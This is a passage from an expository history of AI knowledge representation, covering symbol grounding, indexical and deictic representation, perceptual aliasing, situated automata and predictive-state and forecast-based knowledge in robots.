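Brian Cantwell Smith answered Lenat and Feigenbaum in "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia" (1991). He complained that they had jumped from a broad intuition to a detailed plan without working out the theory in between. For example, they had not explained how the meaning of a stored sentence depends on its use and context. "You have a meeting at 3:30" is useful only to someone who knows who "you" are and what day it is. Robot designers were then taking up this kind of knowledge. Smith also asked whether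 the stored sentences would mean anything to Cyc itself, or only to the people who read them.

Cyc's builders later came closer to Smith's view of context. They gave up on making the whole knowledge base consistent and divided it into many smaller contexts called microtheories. "Tables are solid" can then belong to everyday life and "Tables are mostly empty space" to physics, without contradiction. They also stored knowledge in special forms for fast reasoning, alongside the general logical language, which suggests that McDermott and Birnbaum were right to worry about how knowledge would be used. They did not conclude that writing facts by hand had been a mistake. In "Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI" (2023), Lenat and Gary Marcus recommended combining a system like Cyc with language models, because explicit knowledge lets a system show the steps of its reasoning.

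Stevan Harnad's "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990) is the best-known statement of the worry about who understands the symbols. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more characters. Harnad argued that a program with only symbols is in the same position, and that its symbols have meaning only because we interpret them. He proposed attaching a basic set of names to categories that the system learns to recognise through its senses. If it can recognise horses and stripes, it can then define a zebra as a horse with stripes.

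Hayes's demand for many facts per concept suggests a partial reply on behalf of symbolic AI, because each further axiom excludes some interpretations, as the axiom about blocks moving together excluded the queue. But axioms alone cannot rule out every unintended interpretation. If we let "$A$" name block $C$ and "$C$" name block $A$, and reinterpret every relation to compensate for the swap, all the axioms remain true, however many there are.

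A more practical reply is to connect the symbols to detectors, so that a camera routine adds the sentence "$A$ is clear" when nothing rests on $A$. This meets much of Harnad's demand, but Sutton noticed that the robot may still be unable to recognize its own mistakes. Suppose it classifies an opening as a doorway and then fails to get through. Unless its designers have also given it a test for doorways, it won't treat the failure as a mistake, and people will have to correct it. The detector ties the robot's use of the word "doorway" to a cause in the world, but doesn't ensure that the cause is a doorway rather than, say, a dark rectangle painted on a wall.

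### Canes and pillows

Ring describes a website on which Cyc asked visitors to confirm statements it could not settle. Some could be looked up, such as "Bauxite ore is a natural resource of Greece". Others were comparisons, such as "Most canes are heavier than most bed pillows" and "Most hominids are heavier than most lions". Ring attributes Cyc's difficulty to its lack of experience with the real world. He argues that people can answer without having weighed these things, because they can imagine lifting them.

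For these questions, data would have been enough. Suppose typical canes weigh 0.4 kg and typical bed pillows 0.8 kg, with little overlap. A program with a table of weights can then reject the statement about canes without lifting anything. Ten thousand kinds of object form about 50 million pairs, but the program needs only ten thousand typical weights, with some measure of their spread, to make nearly all the comparisons.

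Lifting two objects can also mislead you about which is heavier. If you hold the 0.4 kg cane level by one end, with its centre of mass 0.45 m from your hand, it exerts a turning force of about 1.8 newton-metres on your wrist. A 0.8 kg pillow held by the middle exerts almost none, so the cane may well feel heavier although it weighs half as much. The effort of lifting an object is evidence about its weight, but it also depends on the grip, just as the number of steps to a wall depends on the wheels.

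Ring's case is stronger for questions that nobody has prepared for. Someone who has handled pillows and canes can usually say at once whether a pillow could be pushed through the bars of a cage, or whether a cane could get it out again. Cyc's staff would have had to foresee which properties of these objects mattered. Experience may also explain why Cyc was short of data, since people who can guess the weight of a pillow have little reason to write it down.

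### Which problems fit Ring's diagnosis

Ring says only that confusing the two kinds of description is "perhaps" to blame for some of symbolic AI's hard problems. He doesn't name the problems in his footnote, so we have to test his suggestion on one problem at a time.

It doesn't fit the frame problem. The difficulty there was to state economically what an action leaves alone, and in 1991 Raymond Reiter published a solution for a wide class of cases that kept the objective vocabulary. For blocks, and assuming that the robot can carry out the action $a$, it looks like this:

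$$on(x,y,result(R,a,s)) \leftrightarrow a = move(x,y) \vee \big(on(x,y,s) \wedge \neg\exists z\,(z \neq y \wedge a = move(x,z))\big)$$

After an action, $x$ is on $y$ exactly when the action put it there, or when it was already there and the action did not move it somewhere else. Block $C$ was on the table and the robot moved only $A$, so $C$ is still on the table. With 20 actions and 100 fluents, about 100 such sentences, plus 20 stating when each action is possible, replace as many as 2,000. Describing knowledge in subjective terms would not have removed the problem. If a robot has hundreds of forecasts and pushes a chair aside, it also has to know which forecasts still hold. It can learn this by trial instead of deducing it, but it then needs experience in place of the logicist's axioms.

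The endless exceptions to "dial the number and you will get into conversation" don't fit either, since Lewis met the same trouble while using only subjective terms. McDermott's complaint about deduction would also apply to a program that deduced facts about its own sensations. His complaint about names is closer to Ring's concern. A programmer who calls a loop UNDERSTAND is over-reading, but programmers can credit a program with more than it does whether they prefer subjective or objective descriptions.

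The diagnosis fits best where designers tried to define something that depends on a body. A seat 45 cm high suits most adults, but a toddler can barely climb onto it, so no fixed height in centimetres captures "good to sit on". McCarthy and Hayes's remark about faces is another example, because people easily recognise a friend but can't state a rule for doing so. Still, Ring goes too far if he means that such things have no objective description. Anyone with a tape measure can check whether a seat is about as high as the sitter's lower leg is long. But to use this description, a robot must know which body in the room is its own.

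## Robots need to know where things are from here, 1979–2002

Two philosophers argued in 1979 that people can know all the relevant facts about the world and still not know what to do, because they don't know who or where they are. This was a problem for symbolic AI, which had set out to give machines facts of that kind. Over the next two decades, some researchers tried describing the world to a robot in terms like "the block in front of me" instead. These descriptions solved the philosophers' problem, but the same description could refer to different things at different times.

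### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with every lap, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped and straightened the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

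An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry calls "I" essential in this case because no other description of him explains why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believes "I am John Perry", which again uses "I". He might see himself in a mirror at the end of the aisle, think "He is making a mess", and speed up to catch the man.

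Perry concludes that we have to distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state and will look in their own cart, although each believes something about a different person. To predict what people will do, we need to know what state they are in.

*Now: Between Indexical Thoughts and Indexical Thought* accepts that action depends on indexicality, but objects to building indexicality into the language of a robot's stored beliefs. Indexicality could instead lie in how reasoning and acting interact. For example, an engineer could wire a robot named R so that the stored sentence "R is leaking" makes its arms straighten its sack, and R would need no word for "I". This is a good objection to the view that the robot must store a special kind of sentence. But the wiring now links "R" to the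 robot that acts, as the word "I" would. If the engineer copies the program unchanged into a second robot, that robot will straighten its own sack whenever it learns that R is leaking.

David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, goes further than Perry. (He is not the C. I. Lewis who tried to translate objects into experience.) He imagines two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in, and therefore know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If this is possible, some knowledge is not knowledge of propositions, since the gods already know every true one. Lewis suggests that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. If the god on the tallest mountain found out where he lives, he would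 ascribe to himself the property of living there, which the other god lacks.

Robert Stalnaker replied in 1981 that the gods are ignorant of a fact about the world. In his view, there is a second possible world just like the first, except that the gods have changed places. A god who doesn't know where he lives doesn't know which of these worlds is the real one. Philosophers disagree about whether these are two different worlds. Even if they are, the reply doesn't help someone designing a robot, because maps of the two worlds would look exactly the same.

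Suppose two identical robots face the same wall, Robot 1 from 2.0 m away and Robot 2 from 4.0 m. Both carry a complete map showing each robot's number and distance from the wall. A robot that doesn't know its own number can't tell from the map whether to forecast 20 or 40 steps to the wall.

### One square ahead

Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque developed these arguments into a logic for robots. In *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action* (1995), they wrote that "the knowledge required for action is generally indexical rather than objective." They had already proved some simple cases in *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans* (1990), for an imaginary robot on a grid. The robot can move forward one square, turn 90 degrees, sense what is on its own square and pick it up.

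In their logic, a robot can reach a goal by an action if it knows what the action is and knows that doing it will bring the goal about. Suppose the robot is on square (3,6) and knows that its gripper is empty and that there is an object on (3,6). It may still be unable to pick the object up, because it may not know that its own position is (3,6). If it knows instead that there is an object *here*, it can pick the object up without knowing any coordinates.

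The same holds at a distance. Let $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ be the object's coordinates minus the robot's, and let $\theta$ be the direction the robot is facing, measured anticlockwise from east. Then the object's position relative to the robot is

$$(\Delta x\cos\theta + \Delta y\sin\theta,\; -\Delta x\sin\theta + \Delta y\cos\theta)$$

where the first number counts squares ahead and the second counts squares to the left. For a robot on (3,5) and an object on (3,6), $\Delta x = 0$ and $\Delta y = 1$. If the robot faces north, the result is (1,0), so it should move forward and pick the object up. If it faces east, the result is (0,1), so it has to turn left first. The object's coordinates are the same in both cases, and are useless to a robot that doesn't know its own position and heading.

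Lespérance and Levesque represent what an agent knows by listing the possibilities it can't rule out, each consisting of a world, an agent and a time. Lewis's two gods have each narrowed the list to a single world, but two agents remain on it. A robot that has read a map but doesn't know where it is has a similar problem, which it can sometimes solve by sensing. If it knows that the only star-shaped object is on (3,6), and it senses a star beneath it, it can conclude that it is on (3,6) and then use the rest of the map.

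Knowing an object's relative position is enough to fetch it, but isn't always necessary. A robot that knows only that an object is somewhere in the ten squares ahead can keep moving and sensing until it finds it. Lespérance and Levesque concede that they can require at most that the robot know some procedure for reaching the object. Knowing such a procedure is already close to a forecast, which also assumes a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop.

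"One square ahead of me" uses squares as well as the agent's own point of view, so it is not a subjective description in the sense defined earlier. An observer can restate it as "one square ahead of robot R", which is objective. The restatement is true whenever the original is, but the robot can act on it only if it knows that it is R.

### The bee I am attacking

Philip Agre and David Chapman had meanwhile written Pengi, a program that did not use names for objects. In a paper also called *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) argued that people decide what to do from moment to moment, and that very simple machinery can do this without an explicit model of the world. The program plays a video game in which the player controls a penguin among bees and ice cubes. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it, and either can kill the other by kicking an ice cube into it. The bees change direction at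 random every few seconds, so a plan to get behind a certain cube and kick it at a certain bee usually fails.

*The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre, 1988) explains that Pengi represents things like the-bee-I-am-attacking and the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking. A conventional program would instead give every object a name, such as BEE-34 or ICE-CUBE-61, and keep track of where each one was. Pengi's approach is called deictic representation (from the Greek for "pointing"), which picks things out by their relation to the agent and their role in what it is doing. If Pengi switches to attacking another bee, that bee becomes the-bee-I-am-attacking, and whatever Pengi could do about the first bee now applies to the new one. Decades later, researchers found that networks trained on the board game Othello represent discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

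Suppose there are 10 bees and 50 ice cubes on the screen, which makes 500 pairs of a bee and a cube to kick at it. A program that reasons in logic can cover them all with one rule containing variables, but then has to search for the pair to put in. A circuit without variables would need 500 copies of the rule, one for each pair. Pengi needs only one copy, because its visual system has already picked out the bee and the cube that matter. This moves the work of finding the right bee into vision, so the part of Pengi that decides what to do could be nothing but logic gates and wires, with no memory. Agre reported that Pengi played slightly better than he did and won from time to time.

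Agre gives two examples of what can go wrong. Sitting outside a café, he put his coffee mug on his newspaper to stop it blowing away. When he picked up the mug to take a sip, the paper started to blow away. He had treated one mug as two things, the-cup-I-am-drinking-from and the-paperweight-holding-down-my-paper. A friend of his went to the office water cooler both when he was thirsty and when his nose was dry. After somebody moved the cooler, he remembered the new place when he was thirsty, but for a couple of weeks he kept going to the old place when his nose was dry. Someone who relied on the objective sentence "The cooler is now by the stairs" would have corrected both habits at once.

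Agre writes that an agent using deictic representation won't be able to tell Monday's CUP-37 from Tuesday's CUP-38 if they have no important differences. So when Pengi is attacking a bee, an observer who knows that the bee is BEE-34 should not conclude that Pengi represents it as BEE-34. Pengi represents it as the-bee-I-am-attacking, and the representation would be the same for any other bee it attacked in the same way.

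### When different places look the same

Pengi could always see the whole board, but most robots can't see behind themselves, and a robot that attends to only a few things at once misses even more. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, studied agents that learn where to look as well as what to do. They found that such an agent often represents different states of the world the same way, which they called perceptual aliasing. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can see only forward. It should back up if there is a battery charger behind it, but it sees the same thing whether or not the charger is there.

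Aliasing can prevent a forecast from ever stabilizing. Suppose a robot predicts how many steps it will take to reach its charger, and two blue doors look identical to it. The charger is 1 step from the first door and 9 steps from the second. If the robot visits the doors equally often, it learns to forecast the average, 5 steps, which is wrong at both doors.

Now suppose the robot is at a junction where it can go straight to the charger in 7 steps or reach the second door in 1. It expects the route via the second door to take 1 + 5 = 6 steps, so it chooses that route, which actually takes 10, and visits the second door more often. When four out of five of its visits to blue doors are to the second, the forecast reaches 7.4 steps. The route then seems to take 8.4 steps, so the robot goes back to the direct one. Visits to the second door become rarer, the forecast falls, and the cycle can start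 again.

Whitehead and Ballard showed that aliasing destabilised the reinforcement learning methods of the time. They designed a system that looks around before it acts and uses a modified learning rule to suppress the effects of aliasing, but it works only for a restricted class of problems. Aliasing also makes it impossible to read the objective distance to the charger from the robot's forecast at a blue door. The agent state is the same at both doors, so even a perfect probe could not extract the distance from it. The robot would need a state that distinguished the doors, which it could get by, for example, remembering how it got there.

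### Blocks with names and blocks without

Many researchers expected deictic representation to help a learner anyway, because it leaves out many details that don't matter. *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (Finney, Gardiol and colleagues, 2002) tested this in a simulated world of blocks. The task was to pick up a green block after removing any blocks on top of it. One kind of agent saw the colour and location of every block and gave each block an arbitrary name. The deictic agents had a focus of attention and one movable marker, so a block could be "the one I'm looking at" or "the one I was looking at".

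The deictic agents came in two versions. "Focused" agents saw the colour of the block in focus, whether it was in the hand, and any marker next to it. "Wide" agents saw colours and neighbouring markers for every marked block. Finney and colleagues used two arrangements of blocks, the second with one extra block as a distraction.

| | Named blocks | Deictic |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying states, first arrangement | 5,760 | 1,200 |
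| Underlying states, second arrangement | 172,800 | 8,640 |
| Possible observations, first arrangement | about 10 billion | 512 (focused) or 4,096 (wide) |
| Possible observations, second arrangement | about 3 trillion | 512 (focused) or 4,096 (wide) |
| Available actions | 5, then 6 | 12 |
| Actions in the best solution | 4 | 9 |

The deictic agents did worse with the extra block, although they should have benefited most from it, since it didn't increase the number of observations they had to deal with. When they used a neural network to learn, they never performed nearly as well as the agents that named the blocks. When they used a learner that grew a decision tree from past observations, they learned faster at first, but they never learned the task as well as the naming agents did with the neural network.

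Looking for the reason, Finney and colleagues ruled out the longer solution and the larger number of actions. The main difficulty was that the same action had very different results depending on where the focus was, which the agent couldn't observe directly. Every learner has to try random actions, and a single one could move the focus and make the agent lose its place.

They found that remembering the past did not fully solve the problem. An agent looking at a red block may need to know whether that block is on top of the green one. It can tell if it has just looked up from the green block, but not if it was looking at the table and then jumped to "something red", and remembering more history won't necessarily help. An agent with a good policy would look at the green block first, but the agent needs to distinguish the situations before it can learn that policy.

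When Finney and colleagues made picking up always take the top block of the stack in focus, and removed the actions that moved markers, the deictic agents learned as fast as the naming agents in the first arrangement and slightly faster in the second. Neither kind found the best solution. The experiment shows that a small description is not necessarily easier to learn from. Pengi had avoided this problem because Agre and Chapman, not the program, worked out where it should look. The experiment doesn't show that deictic representation is bad for learners in general, because the result depended on which actions the agents had. It also averaged only ten runs in the first arrangement and five in the second, and all the learners estimated the value of actions directly, without learning a model of the world.

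Later researchers had more success by restricting what the agent chooses. *Deictic Image Maps* (2018) represents each possible motion of a robot arm by the part of the image around it, so the robot doesn't have to learn to move a focus. A milder form of the same aliasing remains, because the robot can't respond to anything outside that part of the image.

### What a bumper knows

Leslie Kaelbling, one of Finney's co-authors, had earlier worked with Stanley Rosenschein on a way to say what a machine knows without finding any sentences inside it. Their approach, which they called situated automata theory, ascribes knowledge by comparing the machine's internal states with states of the world. Let $W$ be the set of world states that can occur, and let $m(w)$ be the machine's internal state when the world is in state $w$. Then

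$$\text{a machine in state } v \text{ knows } p \iff p \text{ is true in every } w \in W \text{ with } m(w)=v$$

A machine in a given internal state knows $p$ if $p$ must be true whenever the machine is in that state. Under this definition, even a single wire can know something. Rosenschein and Kaelbling used this idea to design circuits. A designer could write down objective conditions and then build a robot that represented them only through internal states that correlated with them.

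Take a robot with a bumper switch that reads 1 when something presses it and 0 otherwise. What the robot knows when the switch reads 1 depends on which world states the designer includes in $W$.

| What can make the switch read 1 | What the robot knows when it reads 1 |
|---|---|
| Only a wall | It is touching a wall |
| A wall or a chair | It is touching a wall or a chair |
| A wall, a chair or a fault in the switch | It is touching a wall or a chair, or the switch is faulty |

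The robot is physically the same in all three rows. Suppose its designer assumed that the room contained only walls, and a cat then walks in and presses the switch. In the designer's model, the robot now knows that it is touching a wall. But it isn't, and nobody can know something false. The definition still holds, because $W$ should have included the cat's visit. The designer's proof was valid, but it started from a false premise about the room.

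The definition gives a precise answer to part of the question about the forecast of 20 steps. If the forecast is always correct and $W$ contains only bare floors and the original wheels, a robot that forecasts 20 knows that the wall is 2.0 m away. If $W$ also contains the carpet and the larger wheels, it knows only that the wall is 1.6, 2.0 or 4.0 m away. So $W$ serves as the "stated range of conditions" in the definition of tracking. The theory gives no method for finding out what belongs in $W$. It is also very strict, because a robot doesn't know something if there is even one possible exception in a million, even if the exception never happens.

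The theory also attributes too much knowledge to a robot. It implies that a robot in a given state knows everything that follows from being in that state, including facts it could never use. If the only wall in the room has a charger on the other side, a robot touching the wall "knows" that there is a charger nearby, even if its circuits could never send it there. An explanation of the robot's behaviour must also show that the robot uses what it knows.

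### Whether a robot needs concepts or symbols

Rodney Brooks drew a more radical conclusion from robots he and his colleagues built at MIT. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he argued that a robot can often sense the world again instead of consulting a stored model of it. His robots consisted of layers of simple control circuits, each connecting sensors to motors, and he expected that adding layers would eventually produce much more intelligent machines.

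David Kirsh replied in "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?" (1991). He accepted that a creature needs no concepts for tasks where its present view determines what it should do. But he thought this isn't true of many human tasks, such as taking precautions against a danger that is out of sight, predicting what other people will do, or following advice. Concepts let us recognise the same thing from different points of view and apply what we learned about it in one situation to another.

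Some of Kirsh's examples require memory more than concepts. A robot that has just turned its back on a charger needs only to remember doing so, and it could store this memory as a prediction of what it would see if it turned around. Advice is a harder case for Brooks. "The charger is in Room 5" can help a robot that has never been near Room 5, but only if the robot can relate these public terms to its own position. Lespérance and Levesque's robot could do this with its map, because their logic included both subjective and objective knowledge.

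Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon made the opposite objection in "Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation" (1993). They argued that systems like Pengi still used symbols. For them, a symbol is a pattern that stands for something, and the-bee-I-am-attacking stands for a bee. It can stand for different bees at different times and still be a symbol, just as the word "I" can stand for different people.

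They are right on this broad definition, but it leaves out a difference that Agre had pointed out. Pengi's names are hyphenated because they have no parts. Nothing about the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty shows that it concerns the same cup as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-within-reach. A logical program with the sentences $empty(C)$ and $reachable(C)$ can use the shared $C$ to conclude that an empty cup is within reach. A system like Pengi can draw that conclusion only if its designers connect those two particular signals. Agre expected many human activities to also require an internal language.

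Calling the signal a symbol also doesn't settle what it stands for. Suppose the game contained a harmless fly that looked and moved like a bee, and Pengi attacked that too. Then "the moving insect I am attacking" would describe what the signal stands for more accurately than "the bee I am attacking". Agre and Chapman could choose "bee" because they knew the game and selected Pengi's categories by hand.

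## Knowledge as predictions about experience, 1991–2021

While Agre and Chapman chose Pengi's categories themselves, Gary Drescher tried to get a simulated agent to construct its own from primitive sensations and actions. His schema mechanism, presented in *Made-Up Minds* (1991), drew on the psychologist Jean Piaget's proposal that children construct their understanding of reality as they grow. A schema joins a context and an action to the result that usually follows, so it has nearly the same form as C. I. Lewis's terminating judgments. According to Ring, Drescher's agent acquired a rudimentary understanding of object permanence, the fact that things continue to exist when out of sight. Ring was less sure that the mechanism was general enough to support many levels of abstraction.

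Over the next three decades, Sutton and others gave exact definitions of knowledge as prediction. With these definitions, we can calculate how much a correct prediction differs from the objective quantity it is named after.

### Knowledge an agent can check

In November 2001, Sutton wrote several short essays about who should be responsible for what an AI system knows. Sutton (2001) complained that the field had neglected its essential objective of letting a system make its own decisions and organise itself. Three days later, in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), he wrote that a successful AI "can tell for itself whether or not it is working correctly". Otherwise a person has to keep checking it, and he later made the same complaint about language models.

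A robot with a complete routine for walking to the lunchroom still needs a separate test to tell whether it has arrived, just as Sutton's robot at the doorway needed one to notice its mistake. A robot could test whether something is a chair by trying to sit on it. If it has a routine for this and can measure its success, it can correct its visual chair detector by itself.

But the robot is then correcting its detector towards "things I can sit on", which is not quite what people mean by "chair". It will learn to include a sturdy crate and to exclude a chair with a broken leg, which people still call a chair. Sutton accepted this because he wanted an AI whose representations might differ from those of others. But if an observer labelled the detector "chair" at the start, that label would become slightly less accurate with every correction.

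Sutton had proposed a general form for such knowledge the year before. In this form, a prediction depends on the state in which the agent makes it, how the agent then behaves, and an outcome that determines when to compare the prediction with what happened. Suppose a bus is certain to come within the hour. An agent that gives each ten-minute slot a one-in-six chance, and treats the slots as independent, will calculate a 33 per cent chance of no bus, since $(5/6)^6 \approx 0.33$. It does better to predict that the bus will come by the end of the hour, which is what it knows and requires no guess about the slots.

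Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, called this approach empirical knowledge representation. She pointed out that designers can build knowledge in, as Cyc's staff did, provided the agent can check it against its own future experience. Sutton also grants in his slides that some things are built in, but his claim that all knowledge of the world is about experience goes much further than Koop's.

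### States made of predictions

An agent's state can also be described in objective or subjective terms. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent with limited senses, the world is always in one of several hidden states, and the agent's belief state consists of the probability it gives to each. Sutton classes the belief state as objective because it concerns states of the world. He prefers what he calls experiential state, which is defined without reference to anything outside the agent.

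In 2001, Littman, Sutton and Singh, in *Predictive Representations of State*, described an experiential state that consists entirely of predictions. They started from tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as $a_1o_1a_2o_2$, and its prediction is the probability that the agent will see those observations, in that order, if it takes those actions. After a history $h$, the predictions for a chosen list of $q$ tests form the prediction vector

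$$p(h) = [P(t_1 \mid h), P(t_2 \mid h), \ldots, P(t_q \mid h)]$$

The list is a predictive state representation if these $q$ numbers are enough to work out the prediction for every other possible test.

Their example has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the agent one position left or right at random, except that a move off either end leaves it where it is. The action "reset" puts it at the right-hand end. The agent sees 1 if it resets when it is already at the right-hand end, and 0 at every other step.

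| Floats since the last reset | Chance of seeing 1 if it resets now | Chance of seeing 1 if it floats once, then resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

The chances keep falling towards 0.2, their value if all five positions were equally likely. An agent can't predict them exactly from a fixed number of past actions. If it remembers only its last ten actions, it can't tell ten floats since a reset from thirty. But the two predictions in the table are enough, because each pair of values determines the next pair.

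Computing the next pair requires a nonlinear rule. Littman and colleagues proved their main theorem for a simpler, linear representation, in which the prediction for any other test is a fixed weighted sum of the predictions on the list. They showed that if a model with $n$ hidden states can represent an environment, a linear predictive state representation of it needs no more than $n$ tests.

The proof assigns each test $t$ a column $u(t)$ of $n$ numbers, its chances of success from each of the $n$ hidden states. If $b(h)$ is the belief state after history $h$, then the prediction for the test is $b(h)u(t)$, the average of those chances weighted by the belief. A search then builds a list of tests, extending them by one action and one observation at a time, and keeps a test only if its column is not a weighted sum of the columns already on the list. Since each column has $n$ entries, the list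 can hold at most $n$ tests. When the search ends, every other test's column is a weighted sum of the listed columns, so its prediction is the same weighted sum of the listed tests' predictions. In the example, the search ends with five tests, as many as there are positions.

If we put the listed columns side by side in a matrix $U$, the connection between the two kinds of state is

$$p(h) = b(h)\,U$$

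In the example, $U$ has an inverse, so an experimenter who knows $U$ can recover the probability of every hidden position from the agent's predictions. An agent whose state is defined only in terms of actions and observations can therefore hold as much information about the hidden world as one that keeps a belief state.

From the agent's predictions, the experimenter recovers only a belief about the hidden state, not the state itself, and that belief is no better than the history allows. After three floats the agent is at one definite position, but the best anyone could do from its stream is to give the right-hand end a probability of 0.375. If two hidden states give the same chance of success on every test, every prediction vector is the same for both. This is true of the robot's room and a copy in which every length is doubled.

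The experimenter also needs the right $U$. In the example, the prediction for "reset and see 1" equals the probability that the agent is at the right-hand end. The prediction for "float, see 0, reset and see 1" is half the probability that it is in either of the two rightmost positions. Doubling the second prediction and subtracting the first therefore gives the probability that the agent is in the second position from the right. Just after a reset, this is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, which is correct. Suppose somebody then tilts the floor so that floating moves the agent right only a quarter of the time. The correct predictions just after a reset become 1 and 0.25, and the old conversion gives 2 × 0.25 − 1 = −0.5. This error is obvious because a probability can't be negative, whereas the incorrect 1.0 m for the robot with larger wheels was believable.

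Littman and colleagues showed that these representations exist, but could only speculate about whether an agent could learn them. *Learning Predictive State Representations*, by Singh, Littman and colleagues, introduced the first algorithm for doing so. The theorem also left out rewards, and a list of tests that is sufficient for predicting every observation can still miss a hidden difference that matters for reward. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) showed that when designers add approximate rewards to such a representation, the behaviour that is best under it may not be best under the hidden-state model. The mismatch disappears if the representation models rewards as accurately as observations.

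### How a forecast is defined and learned

A test fixes every action in advance, which suits "turn left and reach out" better than "walk to the lunchroom". Littman and colleagues suggested predicting the results of options instead. An option consists of a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state; a set $I$ of states in which the option may start; and a function $\beta(s)$, which gives the probability that it stops on reaching state $s$.

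A forecast combines an option with two signals. The cumulant $c$ is a signal that the forecast adds up at every step while the option runs, and the termination value $z$ is a signal that it adds once, when the option stops. If the option stops after $k$ steps, and we count the first action as step 0, the ideal value of the forecast is

$$f(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[c_0 + c_1 + \cdots + c_{k-1} + z_k \mid s_0 = s, \pi, \beta\right]$$

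where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen. For the robot 2.0 m from the wall, $\pi$ is to roll forward, $\beta$ is 1 at contact and 0 elsewhere, $c$ is 1 and $z$ is 0, so the ideal value is 20. If we set $c$ to 0, and $z$ to 1 for success and 0 for failure, the same formula gives a probability. Ring uses this form for the chance of making a basketball shot, and it also fits the bus. The agent waits until the hour is up, and $z$ is 1 if the bus has come.

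The forecast is an average, so it leaves out how much the results vary. A robot that reaches a wall in 10 steps half the time and 30 steps the other half has the same forecast as one that always takes 20.

The agent can't look up the ideal value, and it would learn slowly if it had to finish every option before correcting anything. Temporal-difference learning solves this by comparing each estimate with the next one. Let $\hat f(s_t)$ be the agent's estimate at time $t$. The target is

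$$\xi_t = \begin{cases} z_t & \text{if the option stops at } t \\ c_t + \hat f(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards the target:

$$\hat f(s_t) \leftarrow \hat f(s_t) + \alpha\left(\xi_t - \hat f(s_t)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction.

After a technician changes the robot's wheels overnight, its estimate at 2.0 m from the wall is still 20 steps. One step on the larger wheels brings it to 1.8 m, where it has learned to estimate 18 from the camera image. The target is 1 + 18 = 19, so the error is −1, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the new estimate is 19.5. The robot has started to correct its estimate before touching the wall, and repeated trips will bring it down to 10. The target contains only a count of steps and another of the robot's own estimates, so the estimate can change even though the distance to the wall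 has not.

An agent would learn faster if it could also improve forecasts about options it isn't following. A robot on its way to the kitchen can improve its forecast of the steps to the nearest wall whenever it moves towards that wall. This is called off-policy learning, and it needs mathematical corrections because the robot meets situations more or less often than it would if it were heading for the wall on purpose. In 2011 Sutton and several colleagues presented Horde, an architecture for learning in this way from a robot's ordinary sensations and actions. Ring credits it with training thousands of forecasts at the same time. This showed that an agent could learn that many forecasts, but not whether they were worth having. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) was among the later papers to take up that question.

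### From a fingertip to a floor plan

Ring used a thought experiment to explore how abstract this kind of knowledge could become. His imagined robot can roll forward or backward, turn 30 degrees left or right, or extend its finger. The finger's sensor reads 1 if it touches something and 0 otherwise. Its camera covers only 30 degrees of the scene, and the pixels reach the robot in a scrambled order. At the start, the robot doesn't know which of its inputs come from the camera.

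Ring builds up knowledge of walls and rooms in twelve layers, and everything in them is ultimately a prediction about the touch sensor.

| Layer | Ring's name | What it amounts to in the robot's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Touch | Whether the finger will feel something if it reaches out now |
| 2 | Touch Left, Touch Right | What Touch will be after one turn |
| 3 | Touch map | The same for all twelve directions, arranged like a clock |
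| 4 | Touch Adjacent | Whether the robot can turn until there is something to touch |
| 5–6 | Distance to Touch Adjacent, and a map of it | Steps forward, in each direction, until Touch Adjacent is high |
| 7 | Wall Right, Wall Left | How long the robot could roll with something touchable at its side |
| 8–9 | Distance to Wall, and a map of it | Steps to a place where a layer 7 forecast is high |
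| 10 | Room, Hall, Room Area | Combinations of the wall distances in four directions |
| 11 | Doorway | Something touchable close by on both sides and a room a few steps ahead |
| 12 | Kitchen, floor plan | Which kinds of room the robot can reach from which others |

Each layer reuses earlier ones. Touch Left, for example, uses the Touch forecast as its termination value, so the robot can learn it by turning left and checking the Touch forecast there. For Touch Adjacent, the robot learns an option that turns towards whatever makes Touch high, then forecasts how that option will end. Existing forecasts are also inputs to all the others. If the robot is facing a wall and turns right, the wall moves to eleven o'clock on its map, and the robot can carry over the old forecast even if it no longer sees the wall.

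Ring considers what happens if an obstacle disappears while it is behind the robot. The map still shows the obstacle, and updates its position as the robot turns, until the camera faces that spot and the robot revises its forecasts. The map is wrong for a while, but the robot finds the mistake without anyone's help, which is what Sutton wanted from verification.

Ring built all 47 forecasts by hand and assumed a perfect learner, which was reasonable because he was asking only whether forecasts *could* express such knowledge. But he already knew what rooms and doorways are, and chose definitions that would pick them out. An agent that chose its own forecasts might form categories that don't correspond to any human word. Ring says it is an open question how an agent should choose them. *Making Meaning* (2019) raises a similar concern about predictive knowledge in general. Agents that learn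 this way don't need people to supply their categories, but it is unclear how well the categories they construct capture the environment.

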